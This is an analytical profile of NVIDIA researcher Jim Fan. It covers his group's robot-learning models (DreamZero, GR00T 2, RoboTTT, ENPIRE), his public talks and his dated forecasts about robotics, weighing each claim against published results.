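These figures measure average progress through a task, not how often the robot completed it. In a separate test on a single-arm robot, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of them, compared with 12.5% for the better VLA. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately.

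The training data also suited DreamZero. Ye and colleagues deliberately collected varied demonstrations with little repetition, and they argue that VLAs learn poorly from such data. When the team gave every model 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a particular task, DreamZero performed about as well as the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, and was clearly better only at packing fruit. Its advantage is therefore mainly in unfamiliar situations, and a factory that needs one job done thousands of times may gain little from it.

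VLAs also take less computing power to run. At first DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to produce each set of movements. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds, but the model still needed two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-center processors to update its plan seven times a second. Current VLAs can manage more than 20 updates a second on a consumer graphics card. DreamZero also struggled with work that requires sub-centimeter precision, such as inserting a key. One likely reason is that learning from flat video can leave a model with a poor sense of depth, so that the robot reaches too far or not far enough, as NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns.

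Researchers who favor WAMs have also found problems with them. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that existing WAMs often predict the wrong motion in open-ended settings, partly because adding actions to a video model can damage its ability to generalize. Chen proposes improving WAMs by training them more on videos of objects being handled.

NVIDIA's promotional case for world action models is weaker than the evidence from the DreamZero experiments. *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* cites two robot policies trained with the same recipe, data and computing power, which succeeded in 36.8% and 28.1% of simulated tasks. NVIDIA credits the architecture for the difference, but the better policy started from a model that had already trained on action data from several domains, so the result mainly supports the value of that extra training.

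### GR00T 2

NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on the DreamZero research and introduced it on November 9, 2026, at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin. Like DreamZero, it predicts future images and motor commands together. The biggest change is the amount of human video. According to Yi, the model trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers. In a controlled comparison, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the team added human video. This result is the best support so far for Fan's 2024 bet on video.

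The main test covered 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. Without any demonstrations, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's announcement (Docca, 2026), gives the more flattering figure that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. With one demonstration per task, the average success rate was 71%, and with five it was 95%. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data, so the need for teleoperation has fallen sharply but not disappeared.

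GR00T 2 can also learn a task from a person or a different robot. After watching only human demonstrations of one chemistry procedure, a robot lined a funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65% of attempts. The robot still needed some general movement data from its own body.

These results weaken one of Fan's arguments for humanoids. He had expected human video to help humanoids most, but it also helped the arms with simple grippers used in much of GEAR's 2026 work. In the DreamZero experiments, 12 minutes of human video raised progress on nine unfamiliar tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%, almost the same gain as 20 minutes of video from another robot with grippers. Humanoids may still benefit more, but these experiments did not compare the two body types. The results do not affect the argument that human tools and buildings suit human bodies.

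Brooks's objection about touch also applies to DreamZero, which predicted only video and actions. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world action model" over "video action model" partly because future versions might predict touch or force.

### RoboTTT: giving a robot a longer memory

Most robot models act on the current image or a very short history. In a long assembly job, two stages can look alike, so the robot may repeat or skip one. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) extended the memory of GR00T N1.7, a later VLA in the series, to 8,000 time steps. Yunfan Jiang, who had led VIMA, was first author, and Fan, Zhu and Fei-Fei Li advised equally.

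The method, test-time training, was one of the alternatives to standard transformers that Fan had singled out as promising in 2024. A small network inside the model continues to learn while the robot works. At each step its weights W change according to

W_new = W_old − η · ∇‖f(K) − V‖²

where K and V are two encodings of the current moment, f is the small network and η sets the size of the change. The weights thus come to hold a compressed record of what has happened. Because the small network stays the same size, a longer history doesn't slow the robot down.

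RoboTTT averaged 79% task completion on three assembly jobs with a two-armed robot, compared with 42% for the original model and 56% for the best alternative. The hardest job had ten stages and took about five minutes. RoboTTT finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and no other model finished it. RoboTTT also copied a new circuit layout from one human video in 6 of 10 attempts. Docca lists the paper among six finalists for CoRL's 2026 best paper awards.

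### ENPIRE: coding agents in the robot lab

In Voyager and Eureka, language models wrote, tested and revised code in virtual worlds, where failed attempts had little consequence. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) ran a similar loop on physical robots. Fan, Zhu and Carnegie Mellon University's Guanya Shi were equal advisers on the paper.

People first help a coding agent set up the experiment. They record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and the agent uses the recordings to write a program that recognizes success. The agent also writes a routine that puts the objects back after each attempt, and people check its work. The agent then works alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, running the robot and studying the recordings. When there are several robots, each has its own agent, and the agents share code and copy one another's successful ideas.

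The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4-millimeter holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report policies that reached 99% success, but their measure allows eight retries, so the first-try success rate could be lower. If attempts were independent, a policy that worked 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight tries. The real attempts were not independent, since the robot could react to its earlier failures, and recovering from mistakes is useful in itself. For delicate tasks, the reset routine also placed the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as holding a pin above its hole, so the learned policy did not have to do the whole job.

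Three coding agents, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, all solved the block-pushing task in simulation when they wrote control rules by hand. But two of them failed on the real robot, where friction and object movement varied between trials. The agents also found force readings from the gripper crucial for noticing when an object slipped, which fits Brooks's point about touch.

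Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for block pushing from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than 90 minutes to about 40. But the total text the language models had to process grew much faster than the time fell. Each robot was also idle for a larger share of the time because the agents spent longer reading one another's results.

General-purpose models can now also control robots directly, and Fan joked in his CoRL keynote that winter was coming for robotics researchers. Yi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated robot tasks, but took 18.56 seconds per decision. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds. For now, this difference in speed favors a division of labor like the one in GR00T N1. NVIDIA designed GR00T 2 so that a general-purpose agent can plan a job, call the robot model for each movement and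 step in when something goes wrong.

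## Public voice: X, talks and forecasts

Fan explains and promotes robotics research on X as @DrJimFan, an account with about 438,000 followers in June 2026. At the start of 2024, Spencer (2024) called him one of the more recognizable AI influencers on X and LinkedIn in the newsletter article *The Nvidia Patterns*. The New York Times, Forbes, MIT Technology Review and WIRED have all covered his work, according to his RAISE Summit biography.

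Fan's tone is enthusiastic and often personal. After his TED talk, he shared his slides on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and wrote that he had memorized the whole speech because TED speakers have no teleprompter. In 2026 he promised his followers on X that a talk of his would be "the best 20 min you spend today". TraeAI's *Jim Fan*, an automated digest, includes that post and four others from his account. All five promote his talks or NVIDIA's research, including an honorable mention for NitroGen in the best-paper awards at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Five posts are too few to show what he usually writes about.

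Fan comments on a field in which his employer sells products. NVIDIA makes the Jetson computers that go inside robots and the data-center processors used to train robot models. He is open about this, and told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that the chips, the GR00T models and the simulation tools would form one platform for NVIDIA's customers. When he tells founders that the time for robotics has come, he is also describing a market that NVIDIA wants to supply, so his claims are worth checking against published results, which his group often provides.

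### The foundation agent

Fan presented the idea of a foundation agent in a ten-minute talk, "The Next Grand Challenge for AI," at TEDAI San Francisco in 2023. He wants a single model that generalizes across the skills it can perform, the bodies it can control and the worlds it can master.

Voyager moved along only the first axis, since it learned many skills with one body in one game. The third axis is the most unusual, because Fan puts virtual and physical worlds on the same scale. He extends the reasoning behind DrEureka, that reality is just one more simulation, to video games. But he accepts that robotics is harder, because a game-playing agent doesn't have to transfer what it learned in simulation to the real world.

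In the Hugging Face post, Fan credited Yuke Zhu with the argument for one large model over many small ones. The argument rests on the same history of language processing that Fan later cited as a reason to build a generalist robot model first. Its weak point is that language tasks all use text, while robots differ in their joints and sensors, and a game controller has little in common with either. GR00T 2 can learn a task from a different robot, and NitroGen plays many games, but they are separate models, so the foundation agent is still a goal.

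Fan told Sequoia Capital that he also wanted games with characters who remember what a player has told them and can change the story, in worlds that software generates during play. In 2024 he thought Meta's Llama language models could not yet produce behavior varied or engaging enough for this. He added that the characters would have to run cheaply in the cloud or on the player's own device.

### The physical Turing test

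In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Fan opened a 2025 talk by quoting a blog post's claim that AI had passed the test and nobody had noticed. He then proposed a physical version. Sequoia Capital's recording of the talk, *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), went online on May 7 and has had more than 300,000 views.

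*Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*, a write-up by the investment firm Radical Ventures of a session Fan gave for founders, describes the test. A big party leaves your home in a mess. You go to work, and when you return, the house is clean and dinner is ready. If you can't tell whether a person or a robot did it, the robot has passed.

The test sets a demanding goal, because cleaning up an unfamiliar mess takes many different skills, but it is a loose measurement. Fan's householder sees only the result, whereas Turing's judge can keep asking questions. A robot could therefore pass after eight hours of very slow work, or with a human operator steering it from another building. The test also has no required pass rate, so two people could disagree about whether robots had met it.

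The rest of the talk was about how to get there. Fan proposed to make up for the shortage of robot data with simulation, in three stages:

- A digital twin is an exact copy of a robot and its surroundings. Engineers run many copies with slightly different physics.
- A digital cousin keeps the essentials of a real place, while generative models supply new objects and scenes.
- A digital nomad practices inside video that a generative model produces, so nobody has to build the world by hand.

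Each stage offers more variety for less human work, but with less certainty about the physics, since a video model can produce footage that looks right but gets the physics wrong. DreamZero's failures often began with a mistaken video, which shows how this can affect a robot.

Fan's longer-term aim is a "physical API". An API is a set of commands that lets one program use another, and a physical one would let software order jobs in the real world much as it now requests data.

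According to Radical Ventures, Fan sums up his design approach as "data maximalist, model minimalist". The training data can come from many complicated sources, but the model should simply turn images into actions. He traces this preference to AlexNet, the neural network that in 2012 replaced hand-designed stages of image recognition with a single learned system.

### "Robotics: Endgame"

Fan presented "Robotics: Endgame" as the sequel to his 2025 talk. He gave it at the next edition of the same event, which brought more than 150 founders and researchers to San Francisco on April 20, 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). He argued that world action models would replace vision-language-action models, using DreamZero as his main example.

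He made a similar case in Paris that summer, and humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026) records the steps of his argument. His central idea, which he calls the Great Parallel, is that he expects robotics to go through the same stages as language models, in the same order.

| Stage for language models | Counterpart in Fan's plan for robots |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) learns by predicting text | A world action model learns by predicting video |
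| InstructGPT (2022) learns from human examples to follow instructions | A small amount of action data ties the model to a robot's body |
| o1 (2024) uses reinforcement learning to go beyond imitation | Robots practice by reinforcement learning in simulated copies of real places |
| AI agents carry out research (2026) | Robots carry out robotics research |

For the first two stages, Fan cited EgoScale, an NVIDIA project. The team first trained its model on 20,000 hours of first-person human video, with no robot data. They then added 50 hours of recordings from sensor gloves and four hours of teleoperation, after which a robot could sort cards and handle syringes. Fan put the share of human video at 99.99%. By hours it is closer to 99.7%, though his figure is nearly right if the glove recordings count as human data.

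Fan's emphasis on teleoperation has declined. In 2024 he treated it as one of three data sources that a successful strategy had to combine, but by 2026 he described its golden era as 2022 to 2025. He said that in practice a robot collects only about three hours of data a day, so the method cannot grow fast enough.

The later stages are less certain. Reinforcement learning improved language models most on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and code. Checking whether a robot has folded a shirt properly is harder, and each physical attempt takes time. Fan's solution is to scan real places with a phone and let robots practice in the simulated copies, but this brings back the sim-to-real gap. ENPIRE's coding agents give NVIDIA early evidence for the last stage, though people had to help set up the experiments.

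In Paris, Fan said that vacant jobs cost 1.5% of GDP, or more than $1 trillion, and called robotics a "zero-trillion-dollar business", worth nothing today and a trillion dollars in the future. Robot makers could earn that much only if robots could do all the vacant jobs and employers paid the full value of the lost output for them. Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, hosted the evening event, and NVIDIA was a partner.

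### The CoRL talk

Fan introduced GR00T 2 in his CoRL talk on November 9, 2026. According to 易, he opened with a joke about winter coming for robotics researchers and ended by announcing that summer had arrived.

The joke reflects a serious worry that specialized robot models may lose their purpose if a general model can look at a scene, plan a job and control a robot. On the day of the talk, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9% on a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

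Fan answered that everything will become a skill. 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in robot development, gives the fullest account of this part. Fan said the important question was how to build robot skills that are easy to teach by demonstration and easy for a reasoning model to direct. In one demonstration, GPT-6 Astra worked out how to sort garbage and marked the images to guide the robot, and GR00T 2 made the movements. In another, Astra monitored a chemistry experiment and intervened when something went wrong. These demonstrations are a first, limited form of the physical API from the 2025 talk.

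The complete system is also less simple than Fan's minimalism suggests. GR00T 2 may be a simple model that turns images into actions, but a second model supervises it and separate programs handle recovery from errors. According to 易, in a test on three kinds of toy, the full system succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each, compared with 71 to 84 for the robot model alone.

Long jobs are still difficult because errors add up quickly over many steps. Fan said his team was working on tasks of three to five minutes or more, in which a robot walks and handles objects through over 20 steps. If each step works 95% of the time and the robot can't recover from a failure, it completes 20 steps only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If each step works 99% of the time, it completes them 82% of the time.

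Fan also said that robotics research is no longer an elite sport, because frontier models have lowered the barrier to entry. 智东西 describes an example from another NVIDIA event, a small walking robot called Microduck. The developer set the training goal, and AI agents planned the work and built the ramps and obstacles for the simulator. Fan's claim is true of teaching a robot new skills with existing tools. But few laboratories could gather as much human video as went into GR00T 2, so building the base models still takes a rich organization.

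### Forecasts and the record

Fan has made several forecasts with dates. Those from 2024 come from an interview that Sequoia Capital published on September 17 of that year.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "GPT-3 moment" for robotics | 2024 | Late 2026 to late 2027 | Partly met |
| Mature, affordable humanoid hardware | 2024 | Late 2026 to late 2027 | Met on volume, less clearly on price |
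| Coding agents as good as human software engineers | 2024 | About 2034 | Well ahead of schedule |
| Robots doing chores in homes and work in hospitals and factories | 2024 | About 2034 | Early use, mainly in industry |
| Robotics "fully solved" | 2026 | 2040 | Too early to judge |

The first, a "GPT-3 moment" for robotics, became the best known. The Decoder's *Nvidia researcher Jim Fan expects "GPT-3 moment" for robotics* presented it as a prediction, but Fan had called it "pure speculation" and said he hoped for it. He said a model would qualify if its motor control could generalize over a verb such as "open".

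GR00T 2 comes fairly close to what Fan forecast. It succeeds 95% of the time after five demonstrations of a new task, which fits the comparison with GPT-3, a model that became famous for picking up tasks from a few examples. Without demonstrations it succeeds 40% of the time, well short of a model that handles every sensible use of "open", and an average over 50 tasks doesn't show how well any single verb carries over from one object to another. Fan was more modest in Paris that summer, a few months before GR00T 2 came out, when he called world action models the GPT-2 moment for robotics. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* made the same comparison and noted that robots still had trouble untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Fan's forecast runs until September 2027, so it may still come true in full.

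Chinese factories built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to official figures in 智东西, and the total for the year should pass 100,000. In 2024 Fan put the price of a humanoid at about $30,000 and said it might fall exponentially within a couple of years, because a humanoid needs only about 4% of the raw material in a car and the price of a mature product approaches the cost of its materials. In Paris he pointed to a Unitree G1 on sale at Walmart for $40,000 and said that humanoids would hardly ever cost more. The two prices are for different machines from different sellers, but his own examples do not show the fall he described.

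Fan's 2040 forecast has been reported as two different claims. Sequoia Capital titled its video of his 2026 talk "95% sure robotics is fully solved by 2040", though the wording may be Sequoia's. According to a Chinese summary in TraeAI's digest, he is 95% confident that robots will design and build robots on their own by then, which would be much easier to check. Both claims are bolder than what he said in 2024, when he thought anything after the research breakthrough was harder to predict. Speaking with Radical Ventures, he would not give a date for a "GPT-4 moment".

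### Safety, regulation and open models

Fan has said little on record about AI safety, and what he has said concerns robots as products. In the 2024 interview he said that reaching a mass market would require, among other things, safe hardware, privacy, regulation, low prices and mass production, and he expected these to take longer than the research. He told Radical Ventures that he expected robots to succeed first in factories and automated laboratories, where tasks repeat and safety is easier to manage. He expected homes to come later because they are unpredictable and people have to trust a machine in a private space. The industrial projects that 智东西 describes, such as handling returned goods and loading machine tools, fit that order. His views on existential risk and on particular AI laws are not well documented.

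He has been much clearer about open models. At a panel in 2025, the day after NVIDIA openly released GR00T N1, he said the company was on a mission to "democratize physical AI", according to a transcript on HackMD. By summer 2026 he reported 10 million downloads of NVIDIA's GR00T models and robot datasets. NVIDIA has since published 100,000 hours of first-person human video, and 易 reports that it planned to release GR00T 2's weights and code in December 2026. This openness helps researchers who could not train such models themselves, and it also helps NVIDIA, whose Jetson computers can run a fast version of GR00T 2 inside a robot.
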